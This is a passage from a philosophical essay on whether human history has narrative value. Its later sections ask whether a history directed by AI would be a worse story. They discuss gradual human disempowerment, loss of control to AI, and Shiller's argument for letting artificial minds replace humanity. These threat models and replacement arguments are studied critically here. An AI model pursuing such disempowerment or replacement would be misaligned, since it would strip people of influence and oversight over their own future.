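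Recent research gives strong reasons to doubt that this collapse happened. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, a study of the island's radiocarbon dates, compared four models of how the population changed. The researchers could not tell which was best, perhaps because they had few dates, because climate and forest cover had little effect on the population, or both. But none of the fitted models showed a collapse before Europeans arrived. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, mapped the rock gardens in which islanders grew their food. They found far fewer than earlier researchers had claimed, and probably too few to feed the huge population supposed to have collapsed. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience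 and pre-European contact with the Americas*, a genetic study of the remains of islanders from the 1800s, found no trace of a collapse in the 1600s.

The islanders did have bad luck. According to SciTechDaily's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2026), an interview with a climate scientist, annual rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimeters from about 1550 and stayed low for more than a century. The scientists think the islanders adapted. Marshall's *Scientific American* feature, *What really happened on Easter Island?*, also contrasts the new evidence with Diamond's theory. The trees disappeared, but rats that came with the settlers probably did some of the damage.

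The catastrophe came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off many of the islanders and smallpox killed many more. By the 1870s only about 110 people were left. Knowledge of rongorongo, the island's carved script, seems to have died with those who could read it, and nobody can read it now. This is a better example for Masny than the statues, because his account condemns the destruction of a culture by anyone, and the raiders were responsible for much of the destruction here, so he does not need to blame the islanders.

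His account stands without his example, since its premises are about what is valuable. But his claim that Improvement is *typically* better depends partly on how declines usually come about. Masny, again citing Diamond, thinks that negligence, internal struggles and lack of foresight caused well-known collapses at least as much as events beyond anyone's control did. If drought and disease turned out to be the usual causes, the order of good and bad periods would matter much less often than he supposes.

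Some readers will still think that a civilization ruined by a volcano has a worse history than one that begins under the volcano and later flourishes. Masny says they can accept a weaker version of his view, in which neglect is one reason declining histories are worse. This version is easier to believe, and it means the narrative account could be right about other cases.

### Compound X

Masny ends by imagining that we discover Compound X, a resource that could greatly raise living standards everywhere. It will eventually start to run out, and because we cannot replace it, life will then get worse. We could use a lot of it now, improve our lives quickly and then stagnate, or we could save most of it, use it gradually and aim for steady improvement until the end of human history. Masny thinks we should save most of it, though the two plans would be equally good if they produced the same total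 well-being and only that total mattered.

Masny's account gives a clear reason against the quick plan. The early generations would build universities, hospitals and orchestras that they knew their descendants would not be able to maintain. The descendants might do everything they could, so the people who had used up the compound would be mainly responsible for the failure. But this reason doesn't clearly favor a rising history over a level one. If every generation used the same amount, nobody would have to give up what earlier generations had built. He could repeat that people who keep up their culture tend to improve it, but they might also do that if every generation had an equal share of the compound.

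The best plan may also depend on what people use the compound for. If the first generation used a large share of it to eradicate malaria, later generations would not need any of it to keep the disease from coming back. If the first generation used the same share to heat larger houses, the benefit would end when that share ran out.

Masny uses the compound as a metaphor for fossil fuels, fresh water, fertile soil, living species and a mild climate. He thinks we should leave our descendants enough of these to sustain and develop the valuable parts of their culture, which is more than they need to survive or even to have lives worth living. By this standard, a coastal community that used up its fish would have failed its grandchildren even if it left them enough money to buy food, because they could not go on fishing.

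## Whether humanity as a whole can be the subject of a story

The grandchildren who can no longer fish belong to a community with a place, a name and a past that its members know about. Humanity is a much looser group, because it includes everyone who has ever lived, and most of them never heard of one another. A good life story is good for the person who lives it, so anyone who thinks human history has narrative value in the same sense must show that humanity is the kind of thing that can have a story.

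### Nobody whose story it is

Masny reports an objection by David O'Brien in *Conservatism Reconsidered*. A life has a clear subject and a history doesn't, so it is hard to see why the narrative structure of a history would have any value. The objection seems to depend on two premises:

1. Narrative structure has value only if it makes things better for someone whose story it is.
2. Human history is nobody's story.

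Human history has a subject in one sense. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1975 that a historical narrative needs a central subject, something that remains the same thing while it changes. A historian of humanity can follow our species from Africa to every continent, just as a historian of the piano can follow the instrument from Cristofori's workshop in Florence to the modern concert hall. But a subject in O'Brien's sense must also be able to fare well or badly, and a piano can't, so it was no better off when builders gave it an iron frame.

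Masny mentions the objection as a difficulty for the narrative account. It doesn't affect his own view, because the value he has in mind is impersonal. A defender of the narrative account could reject the first premise, as he does, or reject the second by arguing that humanity has a welfare, or at least goals, of its own. Before choosing, she needs to know whether there is a single human story.

### Popper on the history of mankind

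In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Quotewise reproduces, Popper says that "there is no history of mankind", only an indefinite number of histories of different aspects of human life. He argues that historians have presented one of these, the history of political power, as the history of the world. He thought this was hardly better than treating the history of robbery or poisoning as the history of mankind, because power politics has mostly been international crime and mass murder.

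Popper thought a real history of mankind would have to include everyone's hopes, struggles and sufferings, and that nobody could write it. *The Critics Criticised*, a socialist reply to Popper, argues that he makes history unknowable. This is unfair, because he thought historians could write good histories of art, technology or poetry. He objected only to treating one of these as the history of mankind.

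Popper's argument is weak if it rests only on the fact that nobody could write the whole story down. Nobody could write down everything that happened in one woman's life either, and her life may still have gone well. But aspects of history can also move in opposite directions. Popper pointed out that one historian could describe progress towards freedom, including the fight against slavery, while another described the growth of oppression, including what white people did to other peoples, and both could be right.

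Suppose scientific understanding scores 2, 5 and 8 over three periods, and the freedom of colonized peoples scores 8, 5 and 2. If we add the two, every period scores 10, and the history is a plateau. A defender of the pattern account can accept this, because she cares about the trend in overall value. A defender of the narrative account cares about how events connect, so she will find it harder to accept. The story of astronomers building on one another's work and the story of an empire taking a people's land don't add up to a third story in which things stay level.

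A life also has aspects that move in opposite directions, as when a man's career flourishes while his marriage fails. But the same man decides whether to take the job in another city and later regrets his decision, so his career and his marriage are parts of one story. The question is whether anything in human history connects its separate parts in the same way.

### Stories told and stories lived

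Some philosophers doubt that even an individual life contains a story until someone tells it. The American philosopher Louis Mink wrote in 1970 that stories are not lived but told. When two people meet, he thought, their meeting becomes the start of a love affair only when somebody looks back on it, and until then it is just an event that a story might later include.

Mink applied this idea to history as a whole in his 1978 essay *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument*. He said historians had given up writing the universal history that Kant hoped for, but still assumed that the past contained one great untold story and that each of them was supplying a piece of it. He thought the assumption was false because stories do not add up as facts do. If you put a list of French kings next to a list of English kings, you get a longer list, but a true story about a French village and a true story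 about an English one usually remain two stories.

In a 1980 essay on narrative, Hayden White, an American historian and theorist of history, asked what a record of the past looks like before anyone has made it into a story. His example was the *Annals of Saint Gall*, a medieval list of years. The entry for 709 notes a hard winter and the death of a duke. Several years have no entry. For 732 the annalist wrote that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday, but not who won or why they were fighting. White thought that historians turn such material into a story by choosing a plot, and that the same events could often make a tragedy in one book and a comedy in another.

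White's argument is strongest when applied to the kind of plot a history has, so it gives us a reason to distrust anyone who says that history as a whole is a comedy or a tragedy. It doesn't show that narrative value belongs only to books, or that past events have no connections worth caring about. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Farmers now use fertilizer made this way to grow food for roughly half the people alive, and Germany used the process to make explosives in the First World War after the British blockade cut off its supply of nitrates. One historian could write the story of Haber's discovery as a triumph and another as a tragedy, but the fertilizer and the explosives came from the same discovery in either case. The narrative account depends on connections like this one, which exist whether or not anyone writes about them.

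David Carr disagreed with Mink and White in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986). He argued that people's experience already has something like the form of a story as they live through it. To hear a melody, you have to keep in mind the notes just played and expect the next ones. To build a shed, you have to see the hole you are digging as a step towards a shed that doesn't exist yet. People constantly explain to themselves what they are doing and revise the explanation when something goes wrong. On Carr's account, a historian who tells a story about them is continuing what they were already doing.

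Carr extended this to groups. When a few friends build a house, one pours the foundation and another does the wiring, and each can truthfully say "we are building a house", though none is building it alone. A group of this kind exists as long as its members understand themselves as "we", with a shared past and something they still mean to do. They often disagree about the story, and the group may break up if they can no longer agree on enough of it. Carr thought communities that last for centuries can live their histories this way, because new members take over the story from older ones.

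His argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody lives a story, but it sets a condition that humanity has trouble meeting. After the sea rose and cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its first people lived for roughly ten thousand years without contact with the rest of the world. They had stories about where they came from and what they owed one another, but they and the Sumerians knew nothing of each other, so neither could have included the other in its stories or its "we."

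People can now speak for everyone in a way they couldn't then. The plaque that the crew of Apollo 11 left on the Moon in 1969 ends, "We came in peace for all mankind." But the people who came were the astronauts, or perhaps the Americans who sent them, and they said they came on behalf of mankind. Someone can act for a group that does nothing itself, as a lawyer acts for a newborn heir.

### The species as a historical subject

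The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty thinks climate change has forced historians to consider humanity as a whole, though not as a "we" of Carr's kind. In *The Climate of History* (2009) he argues that people have become geological agents because together they now affect the planet's climate. Nobody planned this, since billions of people burned fuel for their own reasons. It can't be told fully as the history of a nation or a class, so historians also need the history of the species, including the long period when the climate became stable enough for farming.

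But Chakrabarty says that people never experience themselves as a species. You can feel cold, or ashamed of your country, but you can only infer that you belong to a species that is warming the Earth. He therefore doubts that the species can be a subject for historians as workers or nations have been. At most, he suggests, people may briefly sense that they belong to it when a shared danger appears.

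Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg objected in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that blaming the whole species for climate change hides which people caused it. By their figures, the poorest 45 percent of people produced 7 percent of carbon dioxide emissions around the start of this century, and the richest 7 percent produced half. A Bangladeshi farmer who has lost his field to the sea might reasonably refuse to say that "we" did this. Malm and Hornborg also disputed Chakrabarty's claim that the rich will have no lifeboats if the climate becomes dangerous enough, replying that the rich have had a means of escape in every disaster so far.

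They can both be right, because who caused the danger is a separate question from whom it threatens. A shared danger can make people part of one story even if only some of them caused it. The passengers on a sinking ship have a common fate even if the captain alone steered it onto the rocks. Humanity may be a subject in this limited sense, and more so now than when the Tasmanians were alone on their island. But a common fate is still the fate of many people, and it could end well for some of them and badly for others.

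### What it takes for a group to act

Even if humanity can't live its story as a "we", it might still be an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent has representations of how things are and desires about how they should be, and acts on both. They think companies, courts and states can meet this description even though they have no mind beyond those of their members.

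A group can't meet it just by counting votes. Suppose three members of a town council agree that the town should build a sea wall if and only if the sea is rising dangerously and a wall would hold it back.

| | Is the sea rising dangerously? | Would a wall hold it back? | Should we build one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bashir | Yes | No | No |
| Carmen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

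Each member's views are consistent, but majorities believe that the sea is rising, that a wall would work, and that the town shouldn't build it. List and Pettit proved more generally that no rule can always produce consistent group views if it accepts any consistent opinions the members might hold, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A group therefore needs some procedure for making its views consistent. The council might vote only on the sea and the wall, and let those answers decide whether to build. It would then build a wall that two of its three members opposed. List and Pettit take cases like this as a reason to treat a well-organized group as an agent in its own right, because we can't infer its views from those of its members.

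Humanity has no procedure of this kind. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what people would lose if they lost control because of AI. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An individual or a company with a board can do this. Humanity differs in kind, they say, because it has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives, and no deliberately designed way of noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting. Its goals emerge from billions of people trading, arguing and imitating one another.

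Chin and colleagues still treat humanity as something that can have control. For example, people noticed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and the ozone layer began to recover. Governments have also adopted common goals through the United Nations. Chin and colleagues look further back and count the spread of religions as a slow kind of goal-setting. They suggest that Christianity grew in third-century Rome partly because Christians nursed plague victims whom others abandoned.

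The Roman example shows at most that many Romans changed their goals. It is not evidence of what people in Peru wanted at the time. It is also doubtful that a goal can simply emerge. The price of bread emerges from millions of purchases, but shoppers don't collectively choose it, and most of them would prefer it to be lower.

The ban on chlorofluorocarbons is better evidence, since every member state of the United Nations has joined the 1987 Montreal treaty. For this one purpose, the world's governments had a decision procedure and used it. If humanity becomes an agent, it will probably happen through more agreements like this one. But an agent that came into existence in 1987 to protect the ozone layer didn't domesticate wheat or write the *Iliad*. Those events could be part of the world it inherited without being things it did, just as the French state inherited Roman roads it didn't build.

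It is also not obvious that humanity acting as a single agent would make a better story. Chin and colleagues think civilization has survived shocks partly because it contains many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. A world with one decision procedure could make the same mistake everywhere at once. And the easiest way to make a group's views consistent is to let one person decide everything.

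### Lessons learned from other people's suffering

Masny has another objection to the narrative account, which applies even if human history is one story. Velleman thinks that learning from a misfortune can cancel its badness for the person who suffered it. Suppose a misfortune scores −4 and a later gain in wisdom scores 6. The total is 2 if the wisdom comes from an encyclopedia, but 6 if it comes from the misfortune and cancels its badness.

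Now suppose one woman suffers the misfortune and another, born a century later, gains the wisdom by reading about it. If the lesson cancelled the suffering, the total would be 6 again, even though the first woman's life would be no better. Masny's own example is the long history of discrimination by race and sex. He grants that people have learned a great deal from it, such as how science and education can challenge stereotypes and what people can achieve by acting together. But he finds it implausible that these lessons cancel what the victims went through.

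Treating humanity as one person helps less than it might seem to. *An allegory for the philosophy of history*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, describes a man who lives for a thousand years and forgets whole decades. At eight hundred he researches his past and discovers that he attacked and robbed people when young, that he later seized power and made women subject to men until they rebelled, and that he denounced a friend to the authorities. A sage advises him to be humble, understand and correct his faults, try to balance the evil he did, and work for a better future. The essay then raises the question of whether humanity could come to terms with its past in the same way.

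The sage's advice is good, but he doesn't claim that it will help the people the man harmed. They are dead, and the man accepts that he can't repay them. So even when the wrongdoer is the one who learns, the lesson doesn't make up for the harm to the victims. The comparison also casts humanity as the tyrant and leaves out the women who overthrew him, though they would have as good a claim to be humanity as he has. If they are included, the story is about people harming other people, and no single character did wrong, suffered and learned.

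Nozick made the political version of this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person may accept a painful operation for her own later benefit. But when a government sacrifices some citizens for others, he thought, some people lose and other people gain, and there is no larger being that does both. Anyone who says that humanity gained its wisdom through great suffering should therefore expect to be asked which people suffered.

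A defender of the narrative account can give up the claim that later events cancel earlier suffering and still defend a weaker one. Imagine two histories in which slavery lasts equally long and ends equally completely. In one, people end it because they have read what escaped slaves wrote and can no longer defend it. In the other, it ends because the slaveholders' crop becomes worthless, and later generations never learn what the old barracks were for. The suffering is just as bad in both, but if narrative value is real, the first history may still be better. The extra value would come from how people responded to the suffering, so it gives nobody a reason to be glad that the suffering happened.

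Later events may also benefit some of the victims themselves. David Walker, a Black abolitionist in Boston, published his *Appeal* against slavery in 1829 and died the next year. On Kauppinen's account, abolition in 1865 made his work a greater success. But that depends on what Walker was trying to do, and it does nothing for a child who died on a slave ship.

### Three claims about humanity

When people call history "humanity's story", they may be making any of three claims:

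- **The being claim:** humanity is a being for whom things can go well or badly, apart from how they go for individual people.
- **The agent claim:** humanity is a collective agent that sets goals, and its history is the record of how it pursued them.
- **The process claim:** history is a process whose connections can make the world better, whether or not they are better for anyone.

The being claim would give the strongest support for narrative value, because we could then apply Velleman's account of a life to humanity almost unchanged. It is also the hardest to believe. Perhaps the best argument for it starts from *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), in which Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if minds depend only on how matter is organized, a country whose citizens exchange vast amounts of information and respond together to threats may well have experiences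 of its own. Most readers will take this as a reason to doubt one of his premises. Even if his conclusion is right, humanity would have to be organized in this way to be conscious, and until a few centuries ago it wasn't. A conscious humanity might therefore be younger than the printing press, and the hard early periods in Improvement would have happened before it existed.

Things can go well or badly for a group that has no experiences of its own. For instance, a language community does badly when children stop learning the language. But we can explain this by what its speakers value and lose. Velleman requires that the subject be able to care about its life as a whole, and humanity does not meet this condition. Individual people care about the whole of history, many of them in incompatible ways.

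The agent claim is false of most of the past and true of only parts of the present. Knutzen's relay race offers a way around it, because a team can win even if it isn't a being with a good of its own. This works well for groups that are close enough to teams, such as astronomers who share data and methods across centuries. The health workers who eradicated smallpox also qualify, since they had a goal and could tell when they had reached it. But a Tasmanian woman gathering shellfish eight thousand years ago was not on the astronomers' team, and it doesn't follow from these examples that everyone who has ever lived was on one of these teams, or that all the teams were running one race.

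Knutzen also describes the generations as taking part together in a "cultural drama" and quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who observed that human beings in every age build on foundations laid earlier. Ferguson's observation holds even if humanity is neither a team nor a single being, just as a path across a moor gets clearer as each walker follows the last, though the walkers have no common plan.

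This is the process claim, and it holds up best against the objections. It doesn't require a beneficiary, so its defenders can reject O'Brien's assumption that narrative value must be good for somebody. Narrative value of this kind doesn't cancel anyone's suffering, because it adds nothing to the victims' lives. The claim is also compatible with Popper's view that there are many histories, as long as we look for narrative value in each of them. In 1846 the astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier, using Newton's theory, had calculated it would be. The connection between that calculation and the discovery is part of the history of astronomy, whatever was happening to other people's freedom at the time.

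Masny's account already allows for this. He writes as if humanity had a single culture, but says he does so only for simplicity and that the culture may be local or global. On this view, the history of the world is made up of many separate histories, some of which have recently joined, sometimes with terrible results. British settlers killed many of the Tasmanians within a few decades of arriving, and European diseases killed many more. Averaging Tasmania's history with Britain's and calling the result humanity's progress would leave out one of the clearest cases of people destroying another culture.

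Velleman's examples are about what is good for the person who learned the lesson or saved the marriage, so they don't directly support a value that is good for nobody in particular. A defender of the process claim needs separate evidence, such as the judgment that ending smallpox through vaccination was better than a lucky mutation of the virus would have been, and not everyone shares that judgment.

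## Whether a history directed by AI is a worse story

Le Verrier's calculation led Galle to Neptune, and people's discoveries and decisions have connected much of history in this way. In the town where AI systems design the vaccines, the people are healthy and safe, but their discoveries and decisions no longer determine the future. Someone who values how events connect may therefore think the town's history has become a worse story, even though nobody is worse off.

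### Losing influence without a takeover

AI systems might come to direct history without seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence little by little while every AI system did what its owners asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, the government would lose much of that reason. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

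Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI systems decide, and a country may hand its planning to AI for fear of falling behind its rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

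Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute kind, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. A history that ends this way might score 2, 5, 1, and we can regret it without a theory of narrative value. In the relative kind, people stay rich or grow richer while their share in decisions shrinks towards nothing. The researchers suggest a cultural parallel with many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence within the states around them.

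Relative disempowerment is the useful case here because it need not reduce people's welfare. Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, distinguishes AI systems that dominate people, systems that undermine people's power to get what they want, and systems that play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The town has only the third problem.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. They may be right, but a defender of the additive view can agree by counting that freedom as a good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stopped while AI systems still needed people's help, people would keep some of their influence. The scenario is therefore uncertain,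 but we can still ask how good such a history would be.

### Authors and audience

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a hopeful picture of the same future. He imagines AI helping to defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and renew democracy, all within five to ten years. He expects that seeing these old ideals come true will move many people to tears, apart from what they gain themselves.

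In *Does meaning require authorship?* (2026), Théophile Gervet praises Amodei for accepting that powerful AI would drive much of science and the economy, where other optimists, Gervet included, had assumed that humans would stay in charge. He then asks whether people could still be authors of history "or only its audience", and whether being the audience would be enough. For many people, he thinks, meaning comes from causing good things as well as enjoying them. A doctor wants to save lives, and a teacher wants to shape the next generation. He fears that the future would no longer depend on what people did, even if they still had plenty to do.

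The narrative account makes this fear more specific. Suppose a town builds a dam after years of argument, finds that it has harmed the fishing, and takes it down. The next generation studies what went wrong and builds a better one. In a second history, an AI system picks the right site at the start, and the town builds a good dam there. If the people fare equally well in both, only the first history includes effort, a mistake and a lesson that led to a success. Kant, who thought nature intended people to owe their happiness to their own reason, would have preferred the first.

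The first history is harder to prefer when we think of the families who lived by fishing. In the comparison, something else makes up for their losses, which might not happen in real cases. But even someone who would choose the AI system's dam for the families' sake could think the town had given something up.

### Whether people ever directed history

One reply is that people have never directed history and so cannot lose that role. Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Nobody planned the English language or the city of London, for example. Chin and colleagues cite a recent version of the argument, that we cannot lose control to AI because we never had control.

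Ferguson's remark answers only half of the worry, because he says that these institutions result from human action. Nobody designed English, but its speakers made it and changed it over generations by talking. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and joined in most of their conversations, English would still change without a designer, but people would have much less to do with the changes.

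Arendt gives only partial support to this reply as well. She denied that history has an author, but Gervet ends his essay with her warning that the modern age might end in "the deadliest, most sterile passivity history has ever known". For her, to act is to begin something among other people, who then respond in ways that nobody can foresee. The townspeople still do this when they argue about where to put their bridge, but they cannot do it in science or in disputes between states, because AI systems settle those. So her reason for denying that we are history's authors doesn't answer the worry that we will stop acting in this sense.

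*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more detailed version of the reply. It argues that physics, evolution and early culture shaped the world blindly, and that people are the first who can look ahead and steer. But people steer well only on a small or medium scale, such as when they put up a building or run a vaccination campaign. The people of the 1870s presumably did not hope that their great-great-grandchildren would have nuclear weapons and a warming climate. The essay says this happens because people understand little about the long-term effects of their actions, many of them care mostly about the near future, and they find it hard to cooperate. Markets and arms races therefore produce results that nobody chose.

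The writers think AI could improve foresight by helping people predict the effects of a policy, and cooperation by negotiating on behalf of thousands of parties who have no time to meet. At some point a person, a group or an AI system might become able to decide which new forces will shape the world. They call this the Choice Transition, and they doubt anyone would ever reverse it.

If they are right, the reply is no longer comforting. Humans may never have directed history on a large scale, but they may be about to get the chance, and they would miss it if AI directed history instead. In the same way, a woman who has never voted still loses something if the government cancels the first election she could have voted in.

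But human steering might not make a much better story for most people, since a few people in one generation could direct it while everyone born later only watched. The essay lists a democratic world republic and an immortal dictator among those who might end up in charge. It also quotes C. S. Lewis, who warned that if one age gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be "the patients of that power".

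The complaint about becoming an audience therefore applies to any future in which very few people take part in the decisions. Anyone who dislikes the town for Gervet's reason should dislike it nearly as much if ten people made the decisions instead of AI systems. A peasant shares in a human dictator's achievements only if humanity is one agent directing its own story, and there is little reason to think it is.

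### AI as humanity's heir

Others reply that the story would still be ours, because AI systems would be our descendants. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would inherit human culture and carry it further than we could, while we faded away like aged parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should plan for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. He has also suggested that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and take pride in them.

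Whether AI systems continue anything of ours does not depend only on how we choose to see them. The granddaughter on the hillside continues her family's story because she farms the terraces and knows who built them. AI systems that had learned from human science and wanted to extend it would continue our story in a similar way. Systems that cared nothing for science, music or friendship would come after us without continuing it.

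A good heir should also be able to enjoy the inheritance. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed Moravec's book in 1990, doubted that a computer could be conscious merely by running a program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a future full of technological wonders with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. This objection applies most strongly to people who want AI to replace us, because in a history directed by AI, people are still there to enjoy the results.

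The most careful argument for replacement doesn't rely on the idea of a story. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that are like ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, and to leave out our cruelty, diseases and unfulfillable desires. He argues that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist. Most people already accept that we should not do great harm to future generations for a comparatively small gain, even though that choice would also change who exists. Shiller finds it hard to see why we should count harms in such cases but not benefits.

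He concludes that once artificial creatures could live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should let our species end and give the resources to them. He does not want anyone to force this on people, or anyone to kill themselves. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. The additive view supports him if the creatures' period scored 12 where a human one would have scored 8, because the history would then total 19 instead of 15.

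Shiller considers the objection that human beings add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He treats any further attachment to our species as a bias, like favoring one's own race or sex. But Cohen's reason to keep valuable things applies to everyone, so it is not favoritism. If humanity is one of those things, an impartial visitor from another planet would have a reason to want humanity to continue.

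Shiller admits that skeptics may take his argument to show that at least one of its assumptions is false, and he invites them to say which. They might deny that we could ever know that we had created artificial minds, that our value is so easy to replace, or that we owe future generations so much.

The narrative account does not clearly conflict with his view. If artificial creatures solved problems that human scientists had left to them, their success would connect with our work, and the process claim does not require every participant to be human. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. This seems right for some projects. A mathematician may only want somebody to use her theorem, but a doctor who spends her life on a human disease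 needs human patients.

### Good lives within a plot that AI directs

People might still have good stories of their own even if they no longer direct history. Amodei thinks it is probably a mistake to call a task meaningless just because an AI system could do it better. Hardly anyone is the world's best at what they do, and few people mind. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster, though he knows others are much better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult task. He also says hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives empty because we don't hunt.

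Kauppinen's formula supports much of this, since it measures events against a person's own goals. If the woman with the shed wants to work out for herself why a reaction gives off heat, she can succeed completely, and earn her success, even though an AI system already knows the answer. But she can't succeed if her goal is to give chemists an answer they didn't have. Many projects could survive if people cared more about doing a thing themselves and less about the result.

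Shiller allows that this change has a drawback, since overcoming limits we set for ourselves may add less to a life than overcoming limits the world sets for us. A climber who ignores the cable car has still climbed the mountain, but if a village needs medicine, nobody needs her to carry it up when the cable car is running. Gervet's doctor is in the same position. She should be glad when AI systems cure her patients, since she wanted them to get well, but her own life story may be worse because she did so little to cure them.

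Amodei's reply is about the meaning of people's lives, which Knutzen distinguishes from the meaning of a future as a whole. It could be a complete answer for someone like Trisel, who simply adds up the meaning in individual lives, but for Knutzen it doesn't settle what meaning the future as a whole would have. The reply also assumes that whoever directs history will keep leaving room for private stories. People without influence couldn't ensure this, and even if one director left them room, a successor might not.

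### What each account of value implies

Suppose two histories both give people welfare of 2, 5 and 8. In one, people make the decisive discoveries and decisions of the last period, and in the other AI systems do. The accounts of value give these verdicts:

| Account | Is the AI-directed history worse? | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | No, unless taking part is a good in itself | What the scores include |
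| Pattern | Not for its welfare, but perhaps for its loss of human influence | Which goods have trends that matter |
| Narrative | Usually yes | How much the last period owes to people's efforts |
| Unfinished projects | Perhaps not, if the projects reach their goals | Whether people must do the work or understand the result |
| Conservationist | Only if people neglect something valuable | Whether people keep up their skills and institutions |

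On the additive view both histories total 15, unless we lower the last score because human discovery is good in itself.

A defender of the pattern account should ask whether influence over events is one of the goods whose rise or fall matters. Suppose that human influence scores 2, 6 and 6 in the human-directed history and 2, 6 and 0 in the AI-directed one. Adding welfare gives totals of 4, 11 and 14 for the human-directed history, which keeps improving, and 4, 11 and 8 for the AI-directed one, which ends in decline. If influence counted for only a third as much, the AI-directed totals would be 2⅔, 7 and 8, and that history would also improve throughout. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight influence gets, which the pattern account does not specify.

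The narrative account comes closest to the complaint that people have become an audience. But on this account a story is better or worse by degree, and the last period might still owe a good deal to human work. The AI systems would have learned from what people wrote, and people would have built at least the first ones. A history in which AI systems arrived from another planet and did everything would be worse by this standard.

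On Masny's account, it doesn't matter who directs events as long as nobody neglects valuable parts of a culture. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect neglect. They predict that people and companies will stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work, even before it does. If the townspeople's grandparents stopped teaching surgery for this reason, Masny could call that a loss even if every operation went well. Self-government is a harder case. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but AI systems shape the laws and carry them out. A town that votes on questions its vote can't settle has probably neglected its democracy, even if it runs its elections well.

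### Whether humanity's team can win with an AI runner

Knutzen's account is the hardest to apply, but mathematics already offers something like a test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant.

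The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims. OpenAI wrote about 42 percent of the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after the release and has revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

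Suppose that most of the results survive, and that AI systems go on to complete the scientific understanding of nature. As before, let the finished project be worth 10 and let people have done 40 percent of it. If we treat scientists as a team, we can apply Kauppinen's formula to the team's success. Say that the scientists deserve credit to a degree of 0.9 for what they did themselves and 0.1 for what the AI systems did:

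narrative value = (0.4 × 10 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 10 × 0.1) = 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2

The value would be 9 if people had done all of the work, or if the AI systems belonged to the team and deserved their success as much as the scientists did. Whether humanity's team has won therefore depends mostly on whether the AI systems are part of it.

Knutzen writes that progress in science means "some future human beings carry the baton forward", which seems to exclude AI systems. But he also says we can care that a project reaches its goal whether or not we contribute. So on his view, we could be glad that somebody had completed science and still regret that it was not a human achievement.

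People might claim more credit than 0.1 because they built the systems. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, its engineers deserved some credit for the win, although none of them could have beaten him. But this claim would get weaker if each generation of AI systems designed the next. The engineers who built the first generation would become more like the grandmother who cleared the stones. Later achievements would depend on what they did, but most of the work would not be theirs.

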